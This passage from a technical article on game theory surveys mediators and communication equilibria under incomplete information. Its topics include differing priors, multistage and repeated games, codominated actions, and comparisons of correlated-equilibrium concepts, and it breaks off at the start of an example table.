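The third drawback is that these mediators give up whatever a mediator could gain by keeping players uncertain about one another's types. This follows from the ex post requirement, because the mediators aim at equilibria of the game in which everybody knows the types.

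*Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, 2014) builds on an earlier version of this work and removes the second drawback for a broad class of games. In an aggregative game, a player's payoff depends on their own action and on d numbers that summarise everyone's actions, each a sum of separate contributions from the players. The paper's example is investing, where the gap between buyers and sellers of each stock determines its price. For any objective that is linear in the players' actions, the paper's weak mediator can pick an approximate Nash equilibrium whose value is within a small error of the best. With n players, the error shrinks roughly as √d · n^(−1/3).

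| Result | Games | Checks types? | Needs a prior? | Can the designer choose the equilibrium? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forges (1986) | all finite games | no | yes | yes | none |
| Kearns and colleagues, strong | large, private values | yes | no | no | about n^(−1/4) |
| Kearns and colleagues, weak | large congestion games | no | no | no | about n^(−1/4) |
| Cummings and colleagues | large aggregative games | no | no | yes, for linear objectives | about n^(−1/3) |

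### Whose beliefs the prior describes

Cummings and colleagues think it implausible that millions of investors have common knowledge of one distribution from which nature drew their types. If the players have no such distribution in mind, a mediator can hardly obtain it. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, cite work from the late 1990s in which the economists Dekel and Gul also find the common prior implausible or without clear meaning.

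One reply is that the prior describes what the players believe, and the mediator need not know the true odds. Harsanyi's 1967 paper already gave each player a subjective probability distribution. In the pigeon game, the receiver's belief determines whether he follows "Y". If the mediator has good evidence that A has probability 0.6 but the receiver thinks it is 0.4, the pigeon's reliability must be at most 1/4. A reliability of 2/3, which would suit the mediator's estimate, would fail.

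This reply identifies the right probabilities, but the mediator still has to learn them, and asking the players does not always work. Suppose the states are equally likely and the receiver has a private clue that is right 60% of the time, so he gives state A a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4. The mediator would like to use a reliability of 2/3 in the first case and 1/4 in the second, and asks the receiver which case holds.

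A receiver with belief 0.4 gets 2 + 0.4 · 1/4 = 2.1 if he is honest and obedient. If he claims 0.6, he gets the more reliable pigeon and can play X when it arrives and Z when it doesn't. His expected payoff is then 3(0.4 · 2/3 + 0.6) = 2.6, so he does better by lying. To stop him, the mediator would have to lower the reliability after a claim of 0.6 to 1/4, the same as after a claim of 0.4. If the mediator can vary only the reliability, asking the receiver for his belief therefore achieves nothing.

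The example does show how the theory accommodates unknown beliefs. The receiver's belief becomes part of his type, and the usual constraints apply. The players may also be unsure of one another's beliefs about beliefs, and so on. Mertens and Zamir proved in 1985 that, under some technical conditions, a large enough set of types can always capture all of this, as Myerson notes in his 1991 textbook (excerpted in *Bayesian Games*, 2010). But the mediator too would need an accurate model of the given situation, and Myerson adds that building one may be extremely difficult.

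Players may also simply disagree. In the textbook's example, two coaches each believe that their own team has a 2/3 chance of winning, and these beliefs are common knowledge. No common prior can produce such beliefs. Myerson finds inconsistent beliefs unnatural because the modeller has to assume the difference of opinion instead of deriving it from different information. Vellodi (2010), in *Communication Equilibria and Bounded Rationality*, recounts Morris's 1995 reply that people may have had limited opportunities to learn before the game begins and so may start from different priors.

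The theory of mediators in finite games changes little when players have different priors. Each player's constraints use only that player's own beliefs, so p_i(t_{-i} | t_i) can replace p(t_{-i} | t_i). The constraints remain linear, and the proof of the revelation principle doesn't require comparing players' beliefs. In the pigeon game, the sender's prior appears in no constraint, so the mediator can ignore what she believed before she learned the state.

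A mediator still has at least one equilibrium to copy, because finite games have Bayesian equilibria even without a common prior. With infinitely many types, this can fail. Kojevnikov and Song cite a game from Friedenberg and Meier (2017) that has finitely many actions but no equilibrium when its types include all possible hierarchies of beliefs. They prove that equilibria exist for a wide class of games if some single distribution makes types independent and gives positive probability to everything any player thinks possible. Their method uses this distribution as the common prior of a substitute game and moves the players' differences in beliefs into the payoffs. The same exchange of probabilities for payoffs makes a change of prior in the pigeon game equivalent to a change of stakes.

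Disagreement does affect what people expect from a mediator. A Bayesian expects their own future belief to equal, on average, their current one. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* examines what one person should expect about another's future belief when the two initially disagree. Suppose that the receiver puts the probability of A at 0.4, the sender (before learning the state) puts it at 0.7, and the pigeon arrives a quarter of the time if A is true and never otherwise. The receiver will believe in A with probability 1 if the pigeon comes and 1/3 if it doesn't. He expects this belief to average 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 1/3 = 0.4. The sender expects it to average 0.175 · 1 + 0.825 · 1/3 = 0.45, because she thinks the pigeon is more likely to come. Before the game, she therefore expects the mediator to bring him closer to her view.

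The players might also disagree about the probabilities the mediator uses. Vellodi extends communication devices to allow this and, separately, to allow devices that make systematic errors in processing information. He proves that the two extensions give equivalent sets of equilibria, which generalises a 1988 result by Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos on correlated equilibrium.

In a variant of the pigeon game, a wrong belief and an error of reasoning can have the same effect. Suppose the states are equally likely and every pigeon arrives. A receiver who wrongly thinks that half of the pigeons get lost will play Y when none comes, and so will a receiver who knows that they all arrive but infers nothing when none comes. In both cases the sender releases a pigeon only in state A, and her payoff is 2 in either state. The receiver's true average payoff is 2.5, compared with 2.25 from the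 half-reliable pigeon, and both players gain from his mistake.

Vellodi sees two ways to interpret the equivalence between differing priors and faulty reasoning. One is as an implicit defence of the common prior, since dropping that assumption amounts to assuming that someone reasons badly. The other is that anyone who thinks bad reasoning is worth modelling has the same reason to model people with different priors.

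## Games played in several stages

In the games so far, players act only once, but in a price war or an arms negotiation people act many times, learn along the way and react to what others have done. Forges and Myerson both extended mediation to such games in 1986. At each stage, chance makes a move, each player receives a private signal about what has happened so far, and then all players act at once. Players remember everything they have seen, and payoffs may depend on the whole history. A Bayesian game is the special case with one stage, where the signal is the type.

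### Signals or reports at every stage

In a game with several stages, an outside source can send the players messages at different times, and it may or may not receive messages from them. These differences give three equilibrium concepts, each with its own direct form.

| Concept | Players report | Players hear from the source | Direct form of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated equilibrium | never | once, before the game | a plan for the whole game |
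| Autonomous correlated equilibrium | never | at every stage | a rule for this stage, with an action for each history the player may have seen |
| Communication equilibrium | at every stage | at every stage | an action for this stage |

Forges originally called the middle concept extensive-form correlated equilibrium. Since 2008 game theorists have used that name for a different concept, so Forges and Ray call the original one autonomous correlated equilibrium. Its source of advice doesn't know what a player has seen, so the advice must cover everything the player might have seen. The mediator in a communication equilibrium asks players what they have seen and can then recommend a single action to each.

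Each concept allows at least the outcomes of the one above it, because a source that may speak at every stage can also say everything at the start, and a mediator can ignore reports. An example of Myerson's shows that the timing of signals matters. Player 1 first chooses "out", which ends the game with 3 for each player, or "in", after which both play this game:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| top | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
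| bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If all the advice comes before the game, player 2's expected payoff is at most 3. Player 1 would not follow advice to go in and play top, which gives him at most 2, when staying out gives him 3. So if he goes in, he plays bottom, and player 2 gets at most 2. Suppose instead that both players watch a fair coin after player 1 has gone in, and play (top, right) on heads and (bottom, left) on tails. Each then has an expected payoff of 4.5, so player 1 goes in. If he saw the coin before deciding, he would stay out on heads.

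Reports can add still more achievable payoffs, as in Forges's one-stage game with types s and t, where player 2 needed to learn player 1's type.

To write down the multistage condition, let a plan f be a fixed rule that turns all the reports so far into recommendations at each stage. The mediator secretly picks f with probability μ(f) before play begins. Let U_i(f) be player i's expected payoff when everyone is honest and obedient, and U_i(f, σ_i) the payoff when player i alone switches to the strategy σ_i for reporting and acting. Then μ is a communication equilibrium if, for every player i and every σ_i,

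Σ_f μ(f) [U_i(f) − U_i(f, σ_i)] ≥ 0.

A finite game has finitely many plans and finitely many strategies without randomisation, so the conditions on μ are a finite list of linear inequalities. The achievable payoffs again form a convex polyhedron.

Forges proved that direct reports and recommendations are still enough when the solution concept is Nash equilibrium. The mediator simulates each player's part, as in the one-stage proof, but now at every stage. Sugaya and Wolitzky found the existing proofs convincing but informal, so they wrote out a full one.

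### One decision repeated for ever

Forges found a result for one class of infinitely repeated games. Chance picks a state once, and only player 1 learns it. Every day after that, both players act and see each other's actions. Both players' payoffs depend only on the state and player 2's action. Player 2 does not see his payoffs during the game, since they could reveal the state. Payoffs are long-run averages, so the first thousand days don't affect them.

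The theorem states that the correlated equilibrium payoffs of the repeated game are exactly the communication equilibrium payoffs of the one-shot decision problem, in which player 2 acts once. So if the players of the carrier-pigeon game faced the same state every day, signals sent before the first day could achieve exactly the payoffs in the pentagon computed earlier. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, explains the two halves of the proof.

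The first half shows that the repeated game has no equilibrium payoffs outside the one-shot set, even with a mediator who takes reports every day. Given any equilibrium of the repeated game, a one-shot mediator who receives the report k can recommend each action to player 2 with probability equal to the long-run share of days on which player 2 takes that action in state k.

Player 1 has no reason to lie to this mediator. Reporting a false state k′ gives him the same payoff as behaving forever in the repeated game as if the state were k′. He could have done that freely, because his actions affect no payoffs, and he would not have gained from it.

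Player 2 has no reason to disobey the one-shot mediator. His belief about the state converges as the repeated game goes on. From any day onwards he could ignore further news and repeat the action that is best under his current belief, so the equilibrium must give him at least the payoff from doing this. He therefore spends almost all his days on actions that are best under his limiting belief. He learns no more from the mediator's advice than he did in the repeated game, so he obeys it for the same reason as in the proof of the revelation principle.

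The other half shows that a source can reproduce any one-shot mediator without hearing the state. Before the first day, it gives the two players private signals that let player 1 encode a message and player 2 decode it. Player 1 uses his first few actions to send one coded message, and player 2 repeats the decoded action forever. The days spent sending the message do not affect long-run payoffs.

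Forges's article *Correlated equilibria in a class of repeated games with incomplete information* (1985) also shows that a single source with finitely many signals is enough for all the achievable payoffs. One way to see why is that the one-shot set has finitely many corners. The source can hand out a separate code for each corner, and the players can then choose between the codes by a lottery that neither can bias. In the simplest version, both players simultaneously pick 1 or 2 at random, then use one code if the numbers match and the other if they differ. Each code is equally likely to be used as long as at least one player picks 1 and 2 with equal probability.

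Without outside signals, Nash equilibria of the repeated game may not achieve every payoff in this set, and they are much harder to describe. Sergiu Hart characterised them in 1985 with random processes that alternate between stages where player 1 reveals something and stages with lotteries of this kind. In some of Forges's examples, no number of these stages fixed in advance is enough. With outside signals, a finite list of inequalities describes the achievable payoffs.

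### When the informed player's actions matter

If player 1's actions do affect payoffs, the one-shot set no longer describes what players can achieve in a repeated game, partly because they can punish one another. In Aumann's two-by-two game, where nobody has private information, no mediator can give both players more than 3.33 if they play once. If they play every day, they can choose (y1, x2) each time and get 4 each. A player who deviates gains a little for one day, but the other can then hold that player to 1 or less forever, by playing y2 against player 1 or x1 against player 2.

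The other reason is that a player who uses information also reveals it. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s in reports for the US disarmament agency. In one such example from Forges's essay, two states are equally likely, only player 1 knows which holds, and player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains. The table gives player 1's payoff.

| State and player 1's action | left | centre | right |
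|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, H | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| State 1, L | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| State 2, H | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| State 2, L | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In a single round, player 1 can play H in state 1 and L in state 2, which gives him an expected payoff of 1 whatever player 2 does. If he does this every round, player 2 knows the state after the first round and holds him to 0. If he ignores his information, player 2 always plays right and player 1 again averages 0.

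Player 1 does best by revealing a little of his information. On the first day he plays H with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2, and he then repeats that day's action for ever. After H, player 2 thinks that state 1 has probability 3/4, so she loses an average of 3/2 a day if she plays left and 1/2 if she plays centre or right. The case of L is symmetric, so player 1 secures 1/2 a day, and Aumann and Maschler proved that he can't secure more in the long run. He can therefore guarantee a different amount in the repeated game than in a single round. The two amounts are the same in games where his actions affect nobody, which partly explains why Forges's theorem is possible.

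Forges studies this general case in *Communication Equilibria in Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1988). She considers sources that send signals at every stage but receive reports only before the first r stages. With r = 0 the source is autonomous, and with r = ∞ the mediator receives reports throughout. The payoff set can only grow as r rises, and it is smallest for sources that send signals only once, before the game. She characterises these sets and proves that several of them coincide, so some of the added opportunities to communicate do not change the achievable long-run payoffs.

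Lehrer's *Correlated equilibria in two-player repeated games with nonobservable actions* (1992) finds that signals sent before the game yield the same payoffs as signals sent at every stage. Solan's *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibria* (1998) finds a similar equivalence between autonomous sources and mediators who take reports, in games where the players' actions affect which game they face next. The in-or-out game shows why such equivalences can't be assumed in a short game.

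### Threats nobody would carry out

A Nash equilibrium can rely on a punishment that the punisher would not want to carry out, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works.

The same problem can arise when players act only once, because a mediator adds stages to the game. If some combinations of types are impossible, an honest player may hear a recommendation that could only have followed a lie by someone else. The ordinary constraints give that event zero probability, so they do not ensure that the recommendation is worth obeying. If every combination is possible, any recommendation an honest player hears could have followed honest reports by the others, so the constraints already make it worth obeying.

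We return to Gerardi and Myerson's example, in which player 1 never has type v1 when player 2 has type v2. Only player 1 acts, choosing a, b or c. The three rows are equally likely, and each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| Types | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1, t2 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| t1, v2 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| v1, t2 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The mediator would like to give player 1 his best action every time: a for (t1, t2), c for (t1, v2) and b for (v1, t2). But player 2 of type t2 would get 2 instead of 0 against type t1 if she claimed to be v2. The mediator deters her by recommending action a if the reports are v1 and v2, which can happen only if someone lies.

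An honest t2 gets 0 from type t1 and 1 from type v1, an average of 1/2. If she lies, she gets 2 from t1 and −1 from v1, which also averages 1/2. She gains nothing by lying, and no other deviation raises a player's payoff, so this device is a communication equilibrium.

But type v1 knows that player 2 is t2. Action a would give him −1 and b would give him 1, so he would play b even if the device recommended a. Type t2 can foresee this. Lying then gives her (2 + 1)/2 = 3/2, so the device is no longer an equilibrium.

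No other device can repair it. Type v1 always plays b, so player 2's report matters only when player 1 is t1, and both of her types then want c. If one report made c more likely, both types would send it. The probability of c must therefore be the same whether player 2 is t2 or v2. Type t1's expected payoff is then 1/2 instead of 1, and player 1's ex ante payoff falls from 1 to 2/3, which he could get without a mediator.

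### Codominated actions

Myerson's 1986 article deals with such threats by requiring that obedience be sensible even after events of probability zero. A sequential communication equilibrium is a communication equilibrium together with beliefs for every event, including those of probability zero, under which no player ever expects to gain by misreporting or disobeying. These beliefs are limits of ordinary conditional probabilities as the chance of mistakes, possibly by the mediator, goes to zero.

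Checking every possible belief would be laborious. Myerson found a shortcut by identifying the actions that a mediator could never persuade anyone to take. In the one-stage case, let B name a set of actions B_i(t_i) for each type of each player. The collection B is codominated if no probability distribution π over possible types and actions has both of these properties:

- with positive probability, some player receives a recommendation in B;
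- every player who receives such a recommendation is willing to obey it, so that for each type t_i, each a_i in B_i(t_i) and each alternative b,

Σ_{t_{-i}} Σ_{a_{-i}} π(t, a) [u_i(t, a) − u_i(t, (b, a_{-i}))] ≥ 0.

If the mediator ever recommends an action in a codominated collection, some player will disobey. The distribution π need not agree with the prior, because a player who observes an event that had prior probability zero might believe almost anything.

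An action that is always worse than another is codominated on its own, and other actions can be codominated together with it. Suppose that player 2's action R is always worse than L, and that player 1's action D is worth playing only if player 2 plays R. D alone is not codominated, because π can put all its weight on D and R together, but the collection containing both D and R is. The union of two codominated collections is also codominated, so there is a largest one, and a mediator can exclude all the actions in it at once.

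By Myerson's theorem, a communication equilibrium is sequential if and only if it never uses codominated actions. In the one-stage game, this condition applies to advice that an honest player could hear only because another player lied. In the example above, action a is codominated for type v1, so the mediator cannot recommend it to that type even after an impossible pair of reports.

In games with several stages, one applies the same test at each history, starting from the last stage and working backwards, assuming that nobody will take a codominated action later. One then deletes the codominated actions and finds the communication equilibria of the remaining game. The outcomes still form a polyhedron, because the deletion only removes options from a finite game. Myerson also studied the repeated elimination of codominated actions and proved that some equilibria, which he called predominant,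 always survive.

### Whose mistakes explain a surprise

A player who receives advice that should never occur in equilibrium must conclude that someone made a mistake. Myerson allows the player to attribute the mistake to the mediator. Gerardi and Myerson ask which outcomes remain possible if the mediator never errs and only the players can make mistakes.

They find that nothing changes with three or more players. Each player reports a type and a number, which should be 1. If at least two players report higher numbers, the mediator follows one of several lists of alternative recommendations, chosen by the second-highest number. A single player cannot trigger these lists, so nobody gains by misreporting the number. But a player who hears surprising advice can suppose that two others reported their types truthfully and got the number wrong, which supports the same beliefs as a mistake by the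 mediator would.

With two players and a mediator who never errs, a player who gets an unexpected instruction can attribute it only to the other player, and this rules out some outcomes. In one of Gerardi and Myerson's examples, player 1 must be willing to play a after an impossible report, to discourage player 2 from making it. He is willing only if he thinks that player 2 is of type v2 and is about to play e. If the mediator can err, it could have told them to play a and e by mistake, while player 2 still expected something other than a. If the mediator never errs, player 2 must have caused the unexpected instruction herself. She would then know that player 1 might play a, and e would no longer be worth playing.

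Ruling out errors by the mediator also breaks the rule that players need to report only their types. In another two-player example, player 2 has types t2, v2 and w2, and type v1 of player 1 knows that w2 is impossible. After a report of w2, the mediator must recommend a or b to v1 with equal probability, because always recommending a would tempt t2 to lie and always recommending b would tempt v2. But v1 is willing to play a only if he puts the probability of t2 between 2/3 and 8/9, and b only if he puts it between 1/9 and 1/3. Since the mediator chooses by coin toss, v1 has the same belief after either recommendation, so he won't follow both.

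The solution is to give player 2 two extra messages that she never sends on purpose. Type t2 is much more likely than v2 to send the first by mistake, and v2 is much more likely than t2 to send the second. The mediator recommends a to v1 after the first message and b after the second. Type v1 now thinks that t2 has probability 3/4 when he hears "a" and 1/4 when he hears "b", so he obeys both recommendations.

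### When direct communication is still enough

Sugaya and Wolitzky let the mediator make mistakes and ask whether direct reports and recommendations then suffice in every game with several stages. For sequential equilibrium, they do not. Their counterexample has these steps:

1. The mediator recommends A or B to player 1, who chooses A, B or C.
2. Player 1 learns whether a fair coin shows n or p, and the mediator then chooses A or B.
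3. Player 2 learns whether the two choices differ and decides whether to punish player 1.

Player 1 gains 1 if the choices differ, loses 1 if punished and loses 3 by playing C. Player 2 is willing to punish only if certain that player 1 chose C and saw p. The mediator wants to toss a coin between A and B, have player 1 match the result, and deter mismatches by having player 2 punish them.

The threat works only if a mismatch convinces player 2 that C and p occurred, which can't happen under direct communication. After playing C by accident, player 1 would report whichever side of the coin made punishment less likely. The advice to punish would then be no more likely after p than after n, so player 2 would give p a probability of at most 1/2.

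Sugaya and Wolitzky solve the problem by giving the mediator one more message, a "free pass", which it sends only by mistake. This message means that the mediator will almost certainly ignore player 1's later reports, so player 1 has no reason to lie about C or the coin. When player 2 sees a mismatch and is advised to punish, the most likely explanation is that player 1 received a free pass, played C by accident and truthfully reported p, and that the mediator then made another mistake. Player 2 therefore punishes, which makes the threat credible, so the punishment is never needed.

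Direct communication plus one extra message per player at each stage is enough to achieve any outcome that some communication system can achieve in sequential equilibrium. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that these are exactly the outcomes that direct communication can achieve in a Nash equilibrium without codominated actions. One can therefore still find the possible payoffs by using direct communication and deleting codominated actions, as Myerson does, even where achieving them in sequential equilibrium would require the extra message.

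In several kinds of game, even the extra message is unnecessary:

- games in which no player can be certain that another has deviated;
- games with only one player besides the mediator;
- games in which each player acts once and cares only about the state and their own action, such as customers who try a product one after another;
- games in which players only report information and the mediator makes all the decisions;
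- games in which payoffs simply add up over the stages and nobody's private information affects them, including finitely repeated games without private information.

In the first four kinds of game, every Nash outcome is also a sequential equilibrium outcome, so requiring threats to be credible rules out no outcomes. In the last kind, this requirement can rule out some outcomes, but direct communication still achieves all the others. The difficult cases have several players and several stages, and combine private information with actions that the mediator does not control.

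The original form of the revelation principle also holds in every finite multistage game under a more permissive concept, which Sugaya and Wolitzky call conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It lets a player believe that their own earlier slip and a later slip by the mediator had a common cause, whereas sequential equilibrium treats the two as independent. This serves the same purpose as the free pass. If the mediator can't err, the general characterisation fails, as Gerardi and Myerson's two-player example shows, but the results for the first three kinds of game still hold.

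## Mediators that know less or more than the reports

The mediator in a communication equilibrium knows nothing about the players' types except what they report. Economists have extended Aumann's correlated equilibrium to private information in several other ways, which differ mainly in how much the source of advice knows. Players have no reason to worry about privacy when the source knows nothing about their types, and they have no chance to lie to a source that already knows them all.

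### Five versions of correlated equilibrium

Forges compared several of these versions in 1993, and later work added another. The table covers games in which players act once.

| Version | What the source knows | What a player hears |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic-form correlated equilibrium | nothing about types | a full plan, with an action for each of the player's possible types |
| Agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium | each player's type, but uses it only to advise that player | one action |
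| Communication equilibrium | reported types | one action |
| Bayesian solution | true types | one action |
| Bayes correlated equilibrium | true types and facts that no player knows | one action |

The strategic-form version treats a whole plan as a single action and applies Aumann's definition to the resulting game. Let s be a list of plans, one per player, let s(t) be the actions that these plans prescribe when the types are t, and let μ(s) be the probability that the source draws s. The players follow their plans if, for every player i, type t_i, plan s_i and alternative action b,

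Σ_{t_{-i}} Σ_{s_{-i}} p(t) μ(s) [u_i(t, s(t)) − u_i(t, (b, s_{-i}(t_{-i})))] ≥ 0.

Here each player sees the entire plan, including the parts meant for other types. Forges notes that this source suits players who care about privacy, because they report nothing to it.

The agent-normal-form version treats each type of each player as a separate person. The source again draws a list of plans, but type t_i learns only the action a_i that player i's plan assigns to t_i. The inequality therefore also sums over every plan s_i that assigns a_i to t_i. *The power of mediators* (2025) lists several other names for this version, including the Selten model and the population interpretation.

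A Bayesian solution is a device q(a | t) that need only satisfy the obedience inequality. The mediator applies q to the true types, so there is no honesty constraint. Forges calls this mediator omniscient. In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, the mediator may also know things that the players could not work out even by pooling their information.

### Which sets contain which

Forges proved in 1993 that every strategic-form payoff is also an agent-normal-form payoff and a communication equilibrium payoff, and that all of these are payoffs of Bayesian solutions. The arguments are short:

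- Telling each type only its own part of the plan gives players less information to exploit, so a plan that they would follow after seeing all of it still works.
- A mediator can draw the plans, ask for the types and recommend the matching actions. A liar learns one entry of a plan, whereas the strategic-form source would have shown the player every entry.
- An omniscient mediator can do what any of these sources does, and it doesn't have to worry about lies.

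Neither the agent-normal-form set nor the communication equilibrium set contains the other. In Forges's game with types s and t, a mediator who takes reports can give both players a payoff of 1. An agent-normal-form source can give them at most 1/2, because its advice to player 2 cannot depend on player 1's type.

A small change to the earlier coin example shows that the other inclusion fails too. Player 2 now chooses heads or tails instead of observing a coin. Player 1's payoffs are as before: type s earns 1 for choosing the opposite of player 2's side and 0.6 for playing safe, type s′ earns 1 for matching, and both types earn 0 otherwise. The two types are equally likely. Player 2 earns 1 if player 1 plays safe and 0 otherwise, so he is indifferent between heads and tails.

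An agent-normal-form source tosses a coin and tells both player 2 and type s′ to choose the side that comes up. It tells type s to play safe. Everyone obeys, including type s, who knows nothing about the coin and would get only 1/2 from guessing. The payoffs are 0.6 for s, 1 for s′ and 1/2 for player 2.

No communication equilibrium gives these payoffs. Type s′ gets 1 only by always matching player 2. Player 2 can then average 1/2 only if type s always plays safe. But type s could claim to be s′, learn player 2's side from the mediator and choose the opposite, which would give it 1 instead of 0.6. The source achieves this outcome only because type s can't open the envelope meant for s′.

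Forges's inclusions are about payoffs. *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* (2023) proves that they also hold for the probabilities of actions given types and are strict. One of its examples is a communication equilibrium and an agent-normal-form equilibrium but not a strategic-form one.

### Advice that reveals nothing about the others

In an agent-normal-form equilibrium, a player's advice contains no information about the other players' types. The converse, which the economist Kevin Cotter asserted in 1994, is false. Even when no player's advice contains such information, a source that ignores the players' types may be unable to produce that advice. Milchtaich (2013) gives a counterexample in *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*.

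Two players each have type 1 or type 2, all four combinations are equally likely, and each player chooses between two actions. They should choose the same action if both have type 1 and different actions otherwise. A mediator who knows the types can pick at random between the two pairs of actions that fit the rule, so each player is recommended each action with probability 1/2, whatever the other's type.

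An agent-normal-form source would have to fix an action for each of the four types in advance. Type 1 of player 1 would have to match type 1 of player 2, and the other three pairs would all have to differ. This is impossible with only two actions, because if both type 1s choose a, both type 2s must choose b, and then the type 2s match.

Suppose both players get 1 when they follow the rule and 0 when they break it. An agent-normal-form source can satisfy at most three of the four combinations, so the payoff is at most 3/4. An omniscient mediator achieves 1. So does a mediator who takes reports, because the players have the same payoffs and so have no reason to lie.

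Forges re-examined the definitions in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (2006) because of a mistake in the 1993 article. According to Milchtaich, the 2006 article calls a Bayesian solution a "belief-invariant Bayesian solution" if its advice meets a condition like the one in his example. The mistake therefore probably concerned the boundary between these solutions and agent-normal-form equilibria, which Cotter also got wrong. It does not affect the inclusions, which the short arguments above prove directly.

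Tang (2015), in *Hierarchies of beliefs and the belief-invariant Bayesian solution*, links the concept to hierarchies of beliefs, which describe what players believe about one another's beliefs. Two models can give players the same hierarchies but differ in how correlated the players' information is. Tang partially characterises this difference using devices that send players correlated, belief-invariant signals.

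Some physical sources of correlation lie between the agent-normal-form source and the omniscient mediator. Suppose the players in Milchtaich's example share a pair of entangled photons, prepared so that polarisation measurements at angles d apart agree with probability cos² d. Player 1 measures at 0° if his type is 1 and at 135° if it is 2. Player 2 measures at 22.5° or 67.5°. Each player chooses an action based on the result of his own measurement.

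If both have type 1, the angles differ by 22.5° and the results agree with probability cos² 22.5°, or about 0.854. For the other three combinations, the angles differ by 67.5° or 112.5°, and the results disagree with probability 0.854. The players therefore get 0.854 each, more than the 0.75 that any agent-normal-form source could give them, and neither player learns anything about the other's type from their own result. This is a version of the CHSH game from physics.

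*Quantum Advantage in Bayesian Games* points out that games in which all players want the same thing are very special. When interests differ, a device may also have to limit what each type learns. In another of Milchtaich's examples, the source must tell each player an action that depends on the other's type without revealing too much about that type. A player who hears only the action for their own type gives one of the other's types a probability of 0.6 and obeys. If the source didn't know the player's type and instead named an action for each of the player's two types, that probability could rise to 9/13, about 0.69, and the player would disobey. To check that no other source could work without knowing a player's own type, Milchtaich needed a computer to solve a system with at least 256 variables.

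A quantum message can help with such limits, because measuring it to get one answer generally destroys the other. This may be why even separable states, which have no entanglement, can outperform every classical correlation, as *Playing Bayesian games better with separable quantum states* (2026) finds.

Quantum advice, like the advice in a communication equilibrium, can't stop a player from imitating another type. *Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information* (2016) treats its equilibria as kinds of communication equilibrium. A player chooses which measurement to make, just as a player chooses which report to send, so type s in the coin game could still make the measurement meant for s′.

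### A mediator that knows the state

In the carrier-pigeon game at equal odds, the payoffs that a mediator relying on reports can achieve form a pentagon. Without the sender's two honesty constraints, the pentagon is larger.

| Mediator | Corners (sender's payoff, receiver's payoff) |
|---|---|
| Relies on reports | (1, 2), (3/2, 2), (3/2, 9/4), (4/3, 5/2), (7/8, 9/4) |
| Knows the state | (1/6, 2), (3/2, 2), (3/2, 9/4), (1, 3), (1/4, 9/4) |

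If the mediator knows the state, the receiver's best payoff rises from 5/2 to 3, because the mediator can tell him the state, but the sender's best payoff stays at 3/2.

The efficient payoffs that each mediator can achieve lie on the same line, 3S + 2R = 9, where S is the sender's payoff and R is the receiver's. A mediator who relies on reports can achieve only part of it, because the sender lies if the mediator reveals state B too often. A mediator who knows the state can achieve payoffs along the line up to full disclosure, at (1, 3).

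The larger set also contains worse payoffs. Economists often measure this range with two ratios. The price of anarchy is the total payoff of the worst equilibrium divided by the highest total that a planner who chose the actions could reach, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. In the pigeon game, a planner would choose X in state A and Y in state B, for an average total of 4.5.

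| Source of advice | Worst total | Best total | As shares of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 67% and 67% |
| Mediator who relies on reports | 3 | 3.83 | 67% and 85% |
| Mediator who knows the state | 2.17 | 4 | 48% and 89% |

When one set of equilibria contains another, the larger set's best total welfare is at least as high and its worst is at least as low. *The power of mediators* studies the ratios of these best and worst totals to the optimal total in Bayesian games with submodular social welfare, where a contribution adds less to total welfare when others have already contributed more. A bound on the worst Bayesian solution also holds for every narrower set of equilibria that the Bayesian solutions contain, so it limits the harm a badly chosen communication device could do.

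Omniscience can also remove the need to randomise. Milchtaich discusses a game of Gerardi's in which players 1 and 2 have private information, one combination of their types is impossible, and player 3 chooses among four actions. Four rules without randomness always give player 3 his highest payoff, and an omniscient mediator can use any of them. A mediator that relies on reports can use only one of the four. To keep players 1 and 2 honest, it must also choose between two actions with equal probability if they report the impossible combination.

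A mediator who knows all the players' types may still not know everything that matters. Suppose the sender in the pigeon game did not know the state. A mediator who knew only the types would then know nothing useful, and the receiver would always play Y. A mediator who knew the state could still achieve all of the larger pentagon. These outcomes are Bayes correlated equilibria but not Bayesian solutions.

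Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, use the idea to predict behaviour without assuming a mediator. An analyst may know the minimum information that players have, but not what else they have learned. Bergemann and Morris prove that the Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that could arise in a Nash equilibrium if the players had some additional signals. The larger pentagon then contains every pair of payoffs that an analyst should consider possible if the receiver might know anything about the state.

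If the analyst learns that the players start with more information, the set of possible outcomes shrinks. The extra information adds incentive constraints, because a player who knows more is harder to persuade. For example, if the receiver knows the state for certain, he plays X in state A and Z in state B, so only the point (1, 3) remains.

Milchtaich gives a related defence of the Bayesian solution. In one model of the pigeon game, the receiver has two types that know the state. A second model merges them into a single ignorant type. The receiver's choices of X in A and Z in B form an ordinary equilibrium in the first model but require an omniscient mediator in the second. If an equilibrium should remain an equilibrium when types that differ only in what they know about others are merged, one needs a concept about as broad as the Bayesian solution.

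*Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) compares communication equilibrium with a Bayes correlated equilibrium in which the mediator makes recommendations as if it knew all past states, actions and signals. Such a mediator can always imitate one who has to ask the players for this information, so the same inclusion holds in games with several stages.

### Salamanca's game

Forges works through a game devised by Salamanca that shows, unlike the pigeon game, how much a sender can lose because the mediator must rely on reports. The sender is of type 1 with probability 2/5 and type 2 otherwise. The receiver chooses one of four actions. Each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

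| | j1 | j2 | j3 | j4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
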